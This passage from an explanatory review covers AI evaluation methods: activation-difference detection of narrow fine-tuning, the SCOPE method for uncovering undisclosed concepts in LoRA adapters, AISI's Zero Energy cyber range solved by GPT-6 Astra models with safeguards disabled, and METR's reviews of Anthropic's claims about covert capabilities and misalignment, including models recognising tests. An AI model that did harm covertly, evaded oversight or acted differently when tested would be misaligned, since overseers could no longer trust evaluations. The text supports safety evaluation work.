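Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 fine-tuned models. They had trained 20 of these themselves to believe false facts, for example about baking, and other researchers had trained the rest for purposes such as giving risky financial advice. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

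δⱼ = average over the passages of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at token j

They then found the words this difference most resembled, and also added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, but those lists had given it a preference for cats. The words nearest to its activation difference included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although neither the fine-tuning data nor the web passages were about cats.

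To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the clues and five chances to prompt the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. Without the clues, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. The gap was wider for details, such as the particular false facts.

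But the clues are this clear only because the fine-tuning was narrow. When every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, and that signal shows up even in unrelated text. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text almost removed the signal, and the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the general topic. Broad post-training, such as the kind that produces a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

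The method can therefore detect that someone has trained a model on one odd subject, but it can't list what ordinary post-training has added. It also reveals only changes, so it would miss an ability that the model learned in pretraining and kept.

### Undisclosed concepts in image-model add-ons

People share small add-ons called LoRA adapters, which teach an image generator to draw a new character, person or style. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that flagged 15% of 221,304 models and add-ons on one sharing site as aimed at real individuals. Moderators rely mostly on the uploader's description, which may leave out what the add-on is for.

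The researchers' method, SCOPE, starts from the add-on's weights. An adapter adds a matrix ΔW to some of the generator's existing weights. How strongly it responds to an input z is

‖ΔW z‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · z)² + σ₂²(v₂ · z)² + …

Each v is a direction in the space of possible inputs, and each σ is the strength of the response in that direction. The adapter is small, so there are few directions, and the strongest ones should point towards whatever the training pictures had in common. SCOPE searches for prompts whose internal representations lie along the two strongest directions. This step takes little compute because it doesn't generate any pictures.

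SCOPE then draws pictures from a shortlist of these prompts, with and without the adapter. It chooses a prompt whose pictures with the adapter are consistent with one another, resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts, and differ from those drawn without the adapter.

Each method was scored by how far its pictures were from reference pictures of the hidden concept, where 0 would be a perfect match. SCOPE averaged 0.114. The best competing method without hints averaged 0.383, and a method that was shown pictures of the hidden concept averaged 0.183. With random directions instead of the strongest ones, SCOPE's average rose to 0.334, which is good evidence that the strongest directions carry the information.

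SCOPE works best when the uploader used a readable name in the training captions. In matched pairs of add-ons that drew real or invented people, the average was 0.129 with a readable name and 0.252 with a meaningless string. Both averages are below 0.3, the cut-off below which the researchers counted a match.

SCOPE looks for one main concept, so it may miss a second one in the same file. The researchers tested it only on two older families of generator. They also say that a failed search is not evidence that an add-on is harmless. The 3/n bound can't be used here because it applies to random trials that resemble use, and SCOPE is designed to search among prompts that hardly anyone would write.

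### A cyber range with no planted route

In December 2026, a test produced a result that its designers had not expected so soon. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was AISI's hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks). The test was for a specific ability, but it didn't prescribe a method. AISI had not planted any route into the network, so a model had to find one that the designers didn't know about. The technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network's design had gone through a security review.

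GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. In April, AISI had reported the first completion of The Last Ones, a network with much weaker defences.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Failures are weaker evidence. If Sol also had 12 runs and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

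AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the successes don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended, so the results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into well-defended companies. But the models did find attack routes that nobody had planted in the network, which is hard to explain as recall of a published solution.

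An earlier outside test was more reassuring. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets and gave the model different starting access, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, anyone who took Irregular's result as proof that GPT-6 Astra couldn't defeat a hardened network would have been wrong.

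After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, and it treated the lack of proof as a reason for caution. That level covers models that can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

The result also shows that forecasts based on all-or-nothing scores can be unreliable. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Sol never succeeded, but that gave no sign of how close the next models were to succeeding. Counting the stages of the attack that Sol completed might have been more informative.

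### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Developers now have to make an overall judgement from many such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly, the ability to do harm without being noticed. It also argued that severe misalignment affecting a model's conduct generally was very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it. Misalignment here means goals or conduct that the developer didn't intend. In both cases, Anthropic was judging that something it had looked for and not found was probably absent.

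METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

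This distinction matters because evidence that a model has good aims might carry over to a somewhat more capable successor, while evidence that it lacks the ability to do much harm does not. Evidence of inability also depends on how hard people have tried to bring the ability out. Anthropic lists similar worries among the limitations of its report, including that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

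METR's access was limited too, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process. An outside reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find weak arguments in it, but will have trouble finding a risk that the report leaves out.

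METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and covered the risks from using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data for it. METR again found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning. The two reviews cover different risks, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the extra access contributed.

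### Which methods depend on who is right about understanding

Counting a model's successes and failures doesn't depend on any theory of understanding. The 3/n bound and the success rate on Zero Energy would mean the same if the model were a lookup table. Forecasts of rare behaviour are nearly as independent of such theories. They assume a regular pattern in how likely the worst prompts are to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't matter what mechanism causes that pattern.

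The disagreement matters when someone uses a result on one task to predict performance on another. For instance, Automated Capability Discovery records a capability after the model being tested has solved a few examples of a task. That label is probably accurate if the model has learned the rule behind the task, but if it interpolates between familiar cases, it may fail the next example, and the catalogue will then overstate what it can do. If models do interpolate, testers should also vary the wording of every dangerous task, since a model that fails one version may still succeed on another.

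Methods that read a model's internals work only when a few directions in the activations or weights represent what researchers want to find. That doesn't require understanding in any demanding sense, as the model with a preference for cats shows. If an ability is instead spread over hundreds of narrow heuristics, like the ones that track the board in Othello-GPT, no single direction would reveal it. If Sutskever and Hinton are right, general abilities should increasingly rest on compact mechanisms, which would give researchers more to find with these methods.

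On the mixed view, the most promising places to search are tasks that the model narrowly fails. A model that completes every stage of an attack except one probably needs only a better prompt, a tool or a little training to complete the last one. Testers who hold this view would spend less effort repeating tasks that the model always passes or always fails, and more effort changing one condition at a time in tasks where it nearly succeeds.
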